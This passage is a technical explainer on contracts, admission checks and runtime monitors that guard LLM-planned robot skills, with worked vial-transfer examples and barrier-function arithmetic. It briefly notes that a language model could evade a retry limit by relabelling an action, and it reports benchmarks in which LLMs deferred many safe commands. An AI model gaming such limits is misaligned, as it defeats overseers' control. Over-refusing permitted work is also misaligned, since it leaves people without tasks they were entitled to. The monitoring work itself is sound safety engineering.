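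The conditions refer to a world model, which is a database of objects, properties and relations. A hold-condition on contact force therefore works only if another program keeps writing the force into the database, and the vial's position has to be kept current in the same way. *Flexible and Adaptive Manufacturing by Complementing Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Planning* (2023) describes SkiROS2's typical workspaces as ones where the initial world model needs continual correction. If a technician moves vial A and nothing updates the database, the precondition still passes because it is checked against the old position.

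ProSkill turns the contract into a formal model that also runs the robot. *Proskill* (Ingrand, 2024) uses drone takeoff as an example. The skill may start only if no other skill controls the drone's motion, the drone is on the ground, the battery is good and the position estimate is valid. During takeoff, the skill must keep control of the motion, and the battery must not become critical. The manoeuvre should take one to three seconds and can end in three ways: at altitude, still on the ground, or in the air in an unsafe state.

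Software translates these skills into Fiacre, a formal language for systems with timing and parallel processes. One version of the Fiacre model goes to a model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach. The other connects to the drone's real commands and sensors, and an engine runs it 100 times a second. The engineer writes the contract once, and the model checker and the drone use almost the same model.

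For a survey mission with six basic skills, the model checker took 112 hours and found about 1.5 billion classes of states. It also showed that the mission could exceed its time limit, because nothing limits how long it waits for a valid position estimate. An author reading the skills one at a time could easily miss this. In several flights, the drone behaved as expected and landed when its battery became critical.

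The proof covers how the skills fit together, but not how the drone moves. The model assumes that takeoff returns one of the listed outcomes within the listed time, so the proof would be the same if a VLA controlled the takeoff. At runtime the engine can at least detect a skill that takes too long. Fiacre also has no decimal numbers, so the model represents the accuracy of the drone's position only as valid, coarse or invalid. The vial arm's contact force would similarly become "normal" or "excessive", and the proof would not cover the code that compares the force in newtons with the threshold.

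ProSkill takes much of its semantics from a skill language developed at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. Ingrand explains that ONERA's tool, SkiNet, generates a monitor that runs beside the ordinary robot program, whereas ProSkill executes the model itself. He prefers executing the model because the program that runs is then the same model that the engineer checked. SkiNet's approach is easier to add to an existing robot, but SkiNet's skill models contain no timing, so they could not express the 30-second limit on the vial transfer.

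The ROS Contract Language of Luckcuck and colleagues attaches contracts to nodes instead of skills. Each contract lists a node's inputs, outputs and message channels, an assumption A about the inputs and one or more guarantees G about the outputs. It has the meaning

A(input) ⇒ ◇G(output),

where ◇ stands for "eventually". Their main example is the rover, which inspects 12 waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. One node classifies radiation readings as green below 120, orange from 120 and red from 250. Another decides where to go next, and its contract requires the rover to head for the exit if the status is orange or red.

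A tool called VANDA translates the guarantees into monitors for ROSMonitoring, a framework that adds monitoring nodes to a ROS system. These nodes read the messages on the relevant channels and publish a warning when they detect a violation. Over 30 runs, the monitors added negligible time to the mission. This result covers only detecting violations, not holding back each message until a monitor approves it, and the same limit applies to earlier measurements of ROSMonitoring.

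VANDA automates only the last part of the work. Engineers still choose which nodes to model, write the contracts and combine them by hand. They also had to make the decision-making node publish its internal beliefs, such as which waypoint the rover has reached, because the monitors could not otherwise observe them. This makes the monitors less independent of the software they check, since a mistaken belief affects both.

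VANDA also monitors guarantees but not assumptions. This avoids duplicate checks when an assumption is about another node, because that node's guarantee already covers it. No guarantee covers an assumption about the outside world, such as that the radiation sensor works. If that assumption fails, the monitor may report a violation by a node that is working correctly.

### When one skill follows another

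Suppose the planner wants to uncap the vial after the transfer. Luckcuck and colleagues give a rule for such sequences that resembles Hoare's rule of composition, here for two steps:

if A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁, A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂ and G₁ ⇒ A₂, then A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂.

The engineer checks that the first skill's guarantee implies the second skill's assumption (G₁ ⇒ A₂). If the transfer skill guarantees that the vial stands within 3 millimetres of the slot's centre, but the uncapping skill requires it to be within 2, the sequence can fail even though both skills meet their contracts. The engineer can tighten the first contract, relax the second if the uncapping skill tolerates a larger offset, or add a skill that centres the vial.

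The sequence may also work for only some inputs. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) defines the assumption of a combined contract as the set of inputs that the first component accepts and for which its every permitted output is acceptable to the second. If the transfer guarantees 2 millimetres for short vials and 3 for tall ones, and the next skill accepts 2 but not 3, the combined skill accepts only short vials.

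Sharf and colleagues also define when one contract can replace another, with a rule similar to Meyer's for routines. If the limits are linear inequalities, a computer can test this efficiently. The test compares only the two contracts and requires no model of the skill, so it still works for learned skills. However, their test of whether a component meets its contract can't be applied to a VLA, because it requires a linear model of the component and nobody has one.

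Contracts written separately often leave out something the next skill needs. For example, uncapping requires a cap on the vial, but the transfer's postcondition Q does not mention the cap. Q therefore does not imply the next precondition, even though everyone expects the cap to stay on. The author has to add "the cap is still on" to Q, and a sensor has to check it. A planner that treats everything unmentioned as unchanged can work without this addition, unless a skill loosens the cap.

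Even when the first skill's postcondition implies the second's precondition, the precondition is guaranteed only at the moment the first skill ends. For a node that needs inputs from several others, Luckcuck and colleagues assume in their rules that each output persists once it exists. But on a shared bench, someone may remove the vial before uncapping starts, so the monitor still has to test the precondition when the next skill is called.

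Skills from different suppliers can also clash in ways that pre- and postconditions rarely cover. A grasping module may give an object's position relative to the robot's base, while the next module reads it as relative to the camera. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each module in six parts: inputs and outputs, behaviour, resources, permissions, recovery and version. In one of the paper's examples, an upgraded grasping module accepts the same inputs as before and would pass a check of data types, but it now needs a graphics processor. It also tries a new pose after a failed grasp, whereas the old version repeated the same one with more force.

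They tested the idea on bugs that others had documented in ROS systems. They reconstructed a contract from each module's published interface, then ran a checker whose code they had finalized before the test. The checker predicted 10 of 32 bugs (31%) in one collection and 10 of 16 (63%) in another, while the best existing checks predicted at most 19% in either. It raised no false alarms on compositions known to work. The evidence is strongest for resource conflicts and interface changes between versions. They found no documented bugs involving permissions or recovery to test against.

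### Contracts written by language models

Laboratories already have many safety rules, but in prose. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a language model to translate them into a form that a monitor can run. For hydrochloric acid, one rule reads "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." LabGuard turns it into six fields:

- type of constraint: chemical incompatibility;
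- substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite;
- actions it applies to: pour, transfer and mix;
- predicate: the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance;
- severity: high;
- response: block the action.

A compiler uses the type to select a ready-made check from a library, then fills in the substances and thresholds. It rejects translations with missing fields or unregistered substances. The language model is not used in control, so once the rules are compiled, the same state and action always give the same verdict.

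The training data began with 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, a reference work and experts. Paraphrases increased this to 812 examples, and five annotators reviewed each one. Yang and colleagues tested the model on types of sources it had not seen in training. It was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule applies to, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100 (a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly included actions). It got the predicate exactly right in only 23.1% of cases.

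With these translations, 23.8% of simulated episodes contained an unsafe event, compared with 39.5% when the same base model translated the rules without the extra training. Both cases used monitors, so the difference reflects the quality of the translations, not the effect of having a monitor. The monitors probably work with so few exact predicates because of the library. If the type, substances and actions are right, the ready-made check supplies much of what the predicate should have contained.

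In VASO, a language model writes the contract and then revises it. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, start from fixed safety rules, such as "if the robot observes a person, it stops at the next step", and a list of the robot's commands. The model adds a goal for the skill in temporal logic, a template for plans, and a labelling function, which determines from sensor readings and commands whether a proposition such as "stop" is true. The procedure has three steps:

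1. A model checker tests whether any behaviour could satisfy both the goal and the fixed rules. At first 89% of the generated skills passed, and 97% did after one round of feedback.
2. A second language model writes a plan from the contract. Software converts the plan into a state machine, and the model checker searches for a counterexample, an execution that breaks a rule.
3. If there is one, the first model receives a description of the violation and rewrites the contract. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

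The tests used a wheeled robot and a quadcopter, with 11 rules and 400 plans. Plans from the revised contracts reached 97.2% compliance with the rules, while a similar method that revised a plain prompt levelled off near 85%. VASO improves the contract before the robot moves, so it does not replace a runtime monitor. It also handles only skills that run one after another.

The weak point is the labelling function, which a language model writes and nobody verifies. In the rule about people, "observes a person" means that the image detector has reported one. If the detector misses someone, the robot can satisfy the rule and keep driving. The revision step may also rewrite the labelling function along with the template. If that changes the meaning of "stop", a violation could disappear even though the wording of the fixed rule hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues found similar results with automatic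 and handwritten labelling functions, which is some reassurance for these two robots.

### Missing rules and wrong rules

The main objection to skill contracts is that they cover only what their authors foresaw. A monitor also enforces mistranslated rules just as it enforces correct ones. If a manual says to keep a liquid below 80 degrees and the translation requires it to be above 80, all the fields are present and the compiler accepts the rule. A missing rule leaves the robot no worse off than it would be without a monitor, but a wrong one can stop the arm halfway through a pour or block a safe retreat.

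LabGuard's tests give a rough idea of the size of each problem. Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. Monitors built from correct, human-checked translations caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios. The other 16 needed kinds of check that the library did not contain, such as tracking the heat from a reaction. Monitors built from the model's translations caught 41, so 16 of their 29 misses were hazards that the format could not express and 13 came from translation errors. Even the monitors built from correct translations raised false alarms in 4 of the 30 safe scenarios. These proportions depend on which scenarios the researchers chose and may be quite different in a working laboratory.

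Collecting known hazards in shared libraries means that each contract author doesn't have to think of all of them, but a library can still be incomplete. LabGuard's library includes a table of incompatible chemicals, and any pair missing from the table counts as compatible. Allowing the robot to mix only pairs listed as safe would close this gap, but it would also cause more false stops. Contracts based on past failures can miss problems too. Qin and colleagues designed their six-part contract around known kinds of integration failure, and it still missed 22 of the 32 bugs in one collection and 6 of the 16 in the other.

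People who did not write the contract can also review it. When independent reviewers repeated the successful predictions of Qin and colleagues from public material, without the bug descriptions, they corrected three cases in which the original result had been too favourable. Review can also catch requirements lost when a contract is translated into monitor code. The rover's contract requires a return to the exit if radiation is high or if no waypoints remain. In the monitor code that Luckcuck and colleagues print for this guarantee, green radiation alone satisfies the check, even if no waypoints remain and the rover has not returned. A reviewer can find this omission by comparing the contract and the code line by line, but a rule missing from both is much harder to notice.

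Model checkers can search for counterexamples more thoroughly than a reviewer can, but thinking about what a formula allows can also expose a bad specification. One of the rover's rules required it to eventually carry out an inspection after reaching an uninspected waypoint. Luckcuck and colleagues realised that the rover could skip waypoint 4, inspect waypoint 5 and still satisfy the rule, because the inspection command did not name a waypoint. They added a version that refers to the rover's belief about which waypoints it has inspected. This version is closer to what they intended, but it still depends on that belief being correct.

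A counterexample, however, is always an execution that breaks a rule someone has written. Suppose the arm puts vial A into slot B upside down. The source and the gripper are empty, the arm has withdrawn, and the vial is in the right slot, so Q is true. The model checker finds no counterexample, and the monitor passes the success report to the planner. The contract needs another condition, "vial A is upright", and a sensor to test it.

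## What is checked when a skill is called?

When the planner requests "transfer vial A to slot B", the arm has not moved yet, so the monitor can refuse the call without having to stop anything. Admission is the procedure that decides whether the call may start. For the vial contract it has six steps:

1. Validate the arguments. The request has to name a known vial and two known fixtures, and carry a new request number.
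2. Evaluate each precondition on current sensor evidence.
3. Check that the evidence is recent enough for the movements that rely on it.
4. Reserve the arm, the gripper, slot B and the space the arm will move through.
5. Start the clock for the whole task and issue the lease, the expiring permission to command the arm.
6. Admit the call, reject it, or ask a sensor or a person for more information.

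Argument checks take little computation, and they catch many mistakes when the planner is a language model. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks Hoare-style preconditions before a language model's calls to software tools are run. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks in real software systems, the preconditions blocked 17.6% of all calls: 8.4% contained an invented value or object, 5.1% had the wrong format, and 4.1% lacked a required earlier step. About three quarters of the blocked calls therefore failed because of their arguments. A robot planner makes the same kind of mistake when it requests slot B7 in a rack with six slots, and a lookup in the list of fixtures catches it.

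A check that a slot is empty can go out of date before the monitor reserves the slot. Suppose the camera shows that slot B is empty, but another arm then reserves the slot, fills it and releases its reservation. The monitor can then reserve the slot even though it is full. Testing occupied(B) again after the reservation catches this. Reservations also have to become visible in time. *Physical AI* points out that news of an occupied tool is useless if it arrives after the conflict. Reservations bind only the devices that request them, so they do not constrain a technician carrying a rack.

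The system should keep a reservation until the controller reports that it has finished and the sensors confirm this. If the planner cancels the transfer, the arm still needs time to slow down and secure the vial.

### Why "unknown" is not "true"

If the monitor treated a hidden slot B as empty, the arm could push vial A down onto another vial. Counting every unknown precondition as false would prevent this, but the monitor would then report that vial A is absent when the camera cannot see the source fixture. The planner may then request a replacement while the original is still there.

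The precondition P is false if any part is false, true if every part is true, and unknown otherwise. One false part is enough to reject the call, so the system need not investigate the unknown ones first. If P is unknown, the monitor needs a separate response, such as moving the camera, using another sensor or asking a person. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of robot agents, describes a system called HexaAnything whose checks return one of five results: pass, fail, insufficient evidence, blocked or safety stop. A planner can respond to each result differently, which a bare "no" would not allow.

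Sometimes the unknown is whether an earlier call took effect. If the connection broke during the last transfer, vial A may or may not be in slot B. Li, Liang and colleagues at Huawei developed a system that checks device calls against contracts. Their paper, *ADF-EA*, proves that no controller can guarantee truthful completion reports, no duplicate actions and eventual success all at once. The proof compares two histories with identical observations, one in which the action took effect and one in which it did not. To finish the task in the second history, the controller has to act again. Since it cannot distinguish the histories, it also acts again in the first, where it duplicates the action.

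The dilemma goes away if the robot can get more information, or if the device ignores duplicate requests or can undo them. The robot can usually find the vial by looking at both fixtures. Checking is harder if the lost call was to add two millilitres of clear reagent to a clear liquid, because the beaker may look the same whether or not the reagent was added.

Readiness checks can improve a learned skill's success rate as well as its safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes BATON, in which a verifier compares a readiness condition with the wrist camera's view before each call to a VLA. On 26 long tasks, BATON's average success rate was 63.5%, compared with 23.1% for a system with the same VLA and exploration budget. On a real arm, with 20 trials on each of two placing tasks, the rates were 47.5% and 27.5%. BATON also restores the scene when an earlier subtask has disturbed it,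 so the readiness check may account for only part of the gain. The survey still lists a checked contract for each learned skill as an open problem.

### A pose that is too old

The contract's limit on the age of a pose counts from the moment the camera took the image. With the earlier example limits of 500 milliseconds for the age and 20 milliseconds for the clock error, a call could go as follows:

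| Time (ms) | Event | Age plus clock error (ms) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Camera takes an image of vial A | – | – |
| 430 | Pose arrives after waiting in a queue | 450 | Still usable |
| 490 | Monitor evaluates the preconditions | 510 | Too old; request a new image |
| 520 | Camera takes a second image | – | – |
| 580 | New pose arrives without queueing | 80 | Usable |
| 600 | Monitor evaluates the preconditions again | 100 | Admit, if the other checks pass |

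If the programmer had counted from the pose's arrival, the pose would have seemed only 60 milliseconds old at 490 milliseconds, and the call would have passed. At that moment recent(pose) is false, but this means only that the vial's position is unknown, so the sensible response is to look again. Queues easily cause such delays. *Physical AI* gives the example of a model that computes an action in 5 milliseconds but whose input has already waited 100. The system can prevent the backlog by removing images from the queue when newer ones exist, though it may keep the old ones for its records.

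The second image expires at 520 + 500 − 20 = 1,000 milliseconds, and every movement after that needs a newer one. If each pose takes 60 milliseconds to arrive, the camera has to take a new image at least every 420 milliseconds during the approach. If the gripper hides the vial from the camera near the end of the approach, the contract has to specify another source of evidence, such as a camera on the wrist.

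The right age limit for a reading depends on how quickly the measured quantity can change. In ADF-EA's simulated heating task, the evidence is three consecutive readings, taken one second apart by a sensor separate from the heater, and a reading may be up to 20 seconds old. That limit is far too long for a vial on a shared bench. Even in 480 milliseconds, a hand moving at one metre per second can carry the rack 48 centimetres, so a pose can pass the age test and still be badly wrong.

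### Conditions that fail during the approach

A precondition can fail during the approach even if the evidence for it was fresh at admission, for instance if someone moves vial A. *Physical AI* therefore attaches a validity interval to each predicate that the monitor keeps testing.

*BT-Agent* (2026) builds the checks into the skill. Each skill is a behaviour tree, a fixed structure of checks and actions that the robot runs through at regular intervals, called ticks. Before a navigation skill starts, the system checks that the target location is known. At every tick, it checks whether the skill has been cancelled, how long it has been running and whether its own conditions hold. The skill advances only if all these checks pass. The language model that chose the skill can't disable them through the skill's arguments.

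Some preconditions should hold for only part of the call. "Gripper empty" must be true when the transfer starts and become false when the arm takes the vial. "Slot B empty" must remain true until the arm lowers the vial, and the safety interlocks must stay valid until the end. A contract that turned all its preconditions into invariants would stop every successful grasp, so the contract's author has to state when each condition stops applying. ADF-EA includes such a limit, so that an open cabinet, for example, is necessary only until the object is inside.

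Repeated checks shorten the time in which a change can go unnoticed, but they don't eliminate it. The proofs in *ADF-EA* depend on an explicit assumption that either the system processes every relevant change before it acts, or the device guarantees that the condition holds from the observation to the action. A clamp that locks the rack in place could provide that guarantee for the vial, but on an open bench the assumption is often false.

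### Two ways to keep track of the world

ToolGate stores what it knows in a table of typed keys and values, and a tool's precondition is a true-or-false test on that table. A ranking model first gives each candidate tool t a score p(t). The gate then removes the inadmissible tools and rescales the rest:

p*(t) = p(t) · 1[S ⊨ P_t] / Σ_u p(u) · 1[S ⊨ P_u].

Here S is the stored state, the sum runs over the candidate tools u, and the indicator 1[…] is 1 if the precondition holds and 0 otherwise. If three tools score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is inadmissible, their probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. An inadmissible tool can't be selected, however high its score. If no tool is admissible, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined, so the robot needs a defined response, such as rejecting the request or asking for help.

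Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the checks by removing them. With the language model GPT-5.2, average success on MCP-Universe was 57.0% for the full system, 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% without either. Besides blocking bad calls, the precondition gate thus helped the model finish tasks, though checking postconditions helped more.

ToolGate's tasks are software tasks in a largely static test environment, and its design would need changes for a robot. ToolGate updates its table only when a tool's result passes the tool's postcondition, so the table can go out of date when a technician moves a vial, as SkiROS2's world model can. Its tests also return only true or false, with no separate value for a slot that the camera cannot see.

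ADF-EA bases its decisions on the history of each action as well as the current state. Its contracts have four parts: conditions for a call, intended effects, the evidence needed to confirm them, and rules for interruptions. A first call needs valid arguments, an available device, confirmed prerequisites, permission under the task's policy and enough budget for another physical action. When an agent asks to repeat an action such as opening a cabinet, the decision depends on what happened before:

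| What the evidence shows | Response to "open the cabinet" again |
|---|---|
| The last attempt is unresolved, and good evidence shows that the cabinet did not open | Retry, if the contract permits it and retries remain |
| The cabinet did open but has since closed, and the next action needs it open | Allow it as a repair, without using up a retry |
| Nobody can tell whether the last attempt worked | Observe again or stop |
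| The cabinet is still open | Refuse the request as redundant |

Renaming the tool or revising the plan does not give the agent new retries. Without this rule, a language model could get around the retry limit by describing the same action as a new one.

Li and colleagues compared ADF-EA with their own reproductions of ToolGate's published algorithm and of Verified Tool Calls (VTC), which checks the outcome before retrying. They also tested a system that forwarded every request unchecked. Each of the four systems ran once in each of 17 conditions on a simulated device. The task could be completed within the rules in 14 conditions, and the correct response in the other three was to stop.

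| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | VTC | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with adequate evidence, of 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Physical calls that broke a rule | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Improper repeats among those calls | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Unnecessary stops, of 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Permitted physical requests blocked by mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

VTC reached the physical goal in all 14 conditions, but in two of them it lacked adequate evidence that it had done so. The choice of conditions favours ADF-EA's approach, since most involve problems its rules address, such as stale evidence, evidence about the wrong object, and unresolved outcomes. Only two are ordinary permitted requests. The results show that remembering unresolved actions matters when such faults occur, but not how often the faults occur in a laboratory.

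Two other simulated tests show the benefit and the drawback of these rules. In three household episodes, the experimenters closed a container after ADF-EA had confirmed that it was open. ADF-EA rejected the request to place the object, allowed the agent to reopen the container, and completed all three tasks. In three more episodes, the object went into the container, but the evidence confirming this never arrived. ADF-EA rejected all four requests to place it again, and the agents eventually stopped with the container still open. The rejections prevented duplicate actions, but the agents finished none of the three tasks.

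A mapping error can also block a harmless task. Li and colleagues froze their contracts and tried six new combinations of skills. ADF-EA failed to start one because the task required a condition that already held to stay as it was, but the software required an action that would produce it. The three simpler systems completed all six.

### SafeGate: deciding whether to accept the command

The checks so far treat a requested task as acceptable if its preconditions hold. But a command such as "bring the bottle to the person in the bedroom" may be unsafe because nobody knows what is in the bottle. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues) presents SafeGate, which examines each command before a planner turns it into actions, then writes a contract for the commands it accepts.

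First, a language model searches for hazards at three levels: the command alone, the command in this scene, and the command for this user. At each level it checks for physical injury or damage, psychological harm, operation beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous consequences after the task, such as an object left where someone may trip. For each hazard, the model records the severity, whether anything can prevent it, and its level of certainty. It also lists missing information and marks which items are critical.

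The next stage binds each hazard to a template from a library that Obi and colleagues wrote, drawing on the ISO 13482 safety standard for personal care robots. A template contains conditions for preventing one class of hazard, with variables for the objects and people involved. Binding replaces the variables with the vial, person or room in the command. Ordinary code then applies the following rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

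| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A bound hazard is of high or critical severity, and nothing can prevent it | Reject |
| A bound hazard is that severe, and nobody knows whether it is preventable | Defer and ask |
| A hazard has no template | Defer until someone adds one |
| Critical information is missing | Defer and ask |
| A bound hazard is critical, but the model is unsure that it has identified it correctly | Defer and ask |
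| None of these | Authorize |

SafeGate's rules always give the same decision for the same findings, but the findings come from a language model. SafeGate handles uncertainty that the model reports, but if the model overlooks a hazard completely, there is nothing to bind and no missing information to ask about, so the last rule authorizes the command.

For an authorized command, the software combines the conditions from the templates into a contract of invariants, *guards* (preconditions for particular actions) and *abort conditions* (dangers that must never arise). For the vial, an invariant might require the cap to stay on. A guard might allow the gripper to open only when the vial rests in a fixture, and an abort condition might be a person within half a metre of the arm.

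A planner then writes a plan to fit the contract, and a verifier simulates its effects step by step. Let a_i be the plan's i-th action and s_i the predicted state after it. The verifier checks that

- every invariant φ holds in every state: s_i ⊨ φ;
- every guard g holds just before an action of its type: type(a_i) = act(g) ⇒ s_{i−1} ⊨ g;
- no abort condition α ever holds: s_i ⊭ α.

At this stage, SafeGate checks constraints with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. If the plan opens the gripper while the vial is in the air, the verifier identifies the step and the guard that failed, and the planner gets a limited number of attempts to repair the plan. If none succeeds, SafeGate rejects the command. The predicted states describe what each action is supposed to do, so a plan can pass even if the learned skill that carries it out often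 drops vials.

During execution, the monitor tests guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the task permanently.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on a synthetic benchmark of 230 commands for assistance, navigation and manipulation. They compared SafeGate with two language models and with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that check plans against constraints.

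| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

Unlike the language models, SafeGate accepted most safe commands without accepting unsafe ones. GPT-4o also accepted no unsafe commands, but it deferred nearly half of the safe ones. SafeGate was weaker on ambiguous commands, asking for more information in only slightly more than a quarter of cases. It accepted more safe commands than SELP, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison on unsafe commands is somewhat unfair to SELP because, as Obi and colleagues note, SELP assumes that the command is safe and constrains only the planning.

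The benchmark contained 100 unsafe commands, and none were accepted. If they were a random sample of the unsafe commands a robot would meet, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A second test used 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorized 28. A gate that blocked everything would also have scored 30, so this test doesn't measure false stops.

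These figures measure only the gate's decisions on commands, not how well the contract protects a moving robot. Obi and colleagues also ran the later stages, including the runtime monitor, on a real robot, but they report only qualitative results, with no counts of violations caught, violations missed or false stops. *Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, notes that the CaP-X software can use motion-planning services, but the configuration in one reported test had no planning to avoid collisions. A claim about a robot's checks therefore has to specify which ones were switched on.

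SafeGate's runtime checks run before and after each action, so they can also miss a problem that starts and ends during one. If "carry the vial to slot B" is a single four-second action, the arm can press against a rack with 20 newtons halfway through, move clear, and pass both checks.

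## How does the monitor keep force and motion within limits?

The monitor checks and corrects commands many times a second while the arm carries the vial. This works well for position and speed, which depend mostly on the arm's own commands, but a force limit also requires precautions before the arm touches anything.

### Clamping and rejection

The simplest correction is *clamping*, in which the monitor replaces a command outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. With a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second in either direction, the rule for a commanded speed u is

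σ(u) = max(−0.25, min(0.25, u)).

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the term hard clamping for replacing an out-of-range command with the nearest limit. Smooth clamping instead uses a curve such as tanh(u), which flattens towards the limits. This avoids a sudden change of behaviour at the limit but also alters commands that were already within the limits. With limits of −1 and 1, for example, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.46.

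Clamping each direction separately can change the arm's direction of travel. If the skill proposes 0.50 metres per second to the right and 0.10 forwards, and clamping halves only the first speed, the arm heads 22 degrees away from straight right instead of 11. Halving both speeds would keep the direction but slow the movement. Halving both is probably better when the arm lowers a vial into a slot, where a change of direction could press the glass against the rim.

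Rejection blocks the whole command. It suits commands that a small correction can't fix, such as those that contain an invalid number or arrive too late. Rejecting a movement that is merely too fast is crude and risks deadlock.

An arm can still hit a wall when its speed is clamped to a fixed range. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the *safe set*, which contains only states from which the system can stay within its limits. The safe set is like a shield's winning region. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall is in the constraint set but not in the safe set, because it can't stop in time.

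### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* turns the distance to a limit into a limit on speed. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the arm's state x that is positive inside the limit, zero on it and negative beyond it. The aim is to keep

h(x) ≥ 0

at all times. By Nagumo's theorem, it is enough, under some technical conditions, that h does not decrease when it is exactly zero. But an arm could satisfy this on paper by racing to the wall and stopping dead on arrival. A control barrier function therefore imposes a condition that applies everywhere:

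dh/dt ≥ −αh(x).

The constant α sets the maximum rate at which h may shrink, relative to its current value. If the arm reduces h at this maximum rate, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If the arm reduces h more slowly, h stays above this curve.

For a flat wall, h can simply be the distance d to the wall. An arm that approaches at speed v has dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes

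v ≤ αd.

With α = 2 per second, the highest permitted speed at 0.08 metres from the wall is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 metres per second. If the skill outputs 0.25, the monitor reduces the speed to 0.16.

In general, the monitor finds the nearest allowed action by solving a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared quantity subject to linear constraints:

u* = argmin ‖u − u_skill‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

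Here u_skill is the action the skill proposes and u* is the action the robot carries out. If the skill proposes moving at 0.25 metres per second towards the wall and 0.10 along it, the solution reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.16 and leaves the speed along it at 0.10. At distances over 0.125 metres from the wall, the cap on speed towards it is above 0.25 metres per second, so the monitor leaves the command unchanged.

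A computer applies the condition in steps. At 20 steps per second, each step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the arm may use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance per step. If the skill keeps proposing 0.25 metres per second, the arm slows down as follows:

| Time (s) | Distance to wall (mm) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 0.160 |
| 0.05 | 72.0 | 0.144 |
| 0.10 | 64.8 | 0.130 |
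| 0.50 | 27.9 | 0.056 |
| 1.00 | 9.7 | 0.019 |

The length of the step limits how large α can be. If α were above 20 per second, the cap would let this arm move farther than the remaining distance before the next check.

The same condition covers moving obstacles if h includes their motion. If a hand approaches the arm at speed w, the gap shrinks at v + w, and the permitted speed becomes αd − w. At a distance of 0.08 metres, if the hand moves at 0.10 metres per second, the arm can approach it at up to 0.06 metres per second. If the hand moves at 0.25, the permitted speed is −0.09, so the arm has to retreat. With a hand on one side and a wall on the other, there may be no action that satisfies both constraints, and the quadratic program then has no solution.

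### Stopping distance

The condition v ≤ αd assumes that the arm takes up a new speed immediately. A real arm reacts after a delay and then needs distance to brake. With a delay δ and a deceleration a, it travels

d_stop = vδ + v²/(2a)

before it comes to rest. Suppose the delay is 0.05 seconds and the arm can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At 0.25 metres per second, it covers 12.5 millimetres before braking starts and 15.6 while braking, or about 28 in total. An arm 80 millimetres from the wall could therefore have continued at 0.25 for a while and still stopped in time. The barrier with α = 2 slows it earlier than necessary, which costs time but leaves room for errors in the distance measurement.

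A larger α interferes less, but it can demand more than the brakes can deliver. An arm that follows the cap exactly has to decelerate at α²d. At 80 millimetres this is 0.32 metres per second squared for α = 2, well within the arm's ability. For α = 10 it is 8, four times what the brakes can do. The cap would then allow 0.8 metres per second, a speed from which this arm needs 200 millimetres to stop. Solving d_stop ≤ d for v gives a second cap,

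v ≤ a(√(δ² + 2d/a) − δ),

which is 0.47 metres per second at 80 millimetres. A careful design applies whichever cap is lower.

A machine with many joints may have no convenient formula for its safe set. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre first and accepts the command if the simulated arm brakes to rest without crossing a limit. This is practical for complicated machines, but its accuracy depends on the model and tends to fall as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

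### Why force is harder

Before the vial touches the slot, the contact force is zero at any approach speed. A barrier function h = F_max − F therefore doesn't restrict the arm at all until contact, because dh/dt is zero however fast the arm is moving. After contact, the force can rise very quickly. If the contact behaves like a spring with stiffness k, and the arm keeps moving at speed v during the monitor's delay δ, the force rises by

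ΔF = kvδ.

Contact between glass, a metal fixture and a rigid gripper might have a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre. At an approach speed of only 0.05 metres per second and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the force rises by 50,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 25 newtons before the monitor acts. This exceeds the 15-newton limit in the vial contract even though the monitor worked as designed.

The arm also has to brake, so the whole stopping distance counts:

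k(vδ + v²/(2a)) ≤ F_max.

With the same stiffness and delay, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a force limit of 15 newtons, the arm may travel only 0.3 millimetres after first contact, so its maximum approach speed is 0.02 metres per second. This estimate is conservative because the contact also slows the arm. A rubber pad that reduces the stiffness to 5,000 newtons per metre would raise the permitted speed to about 0.09 metres per second.

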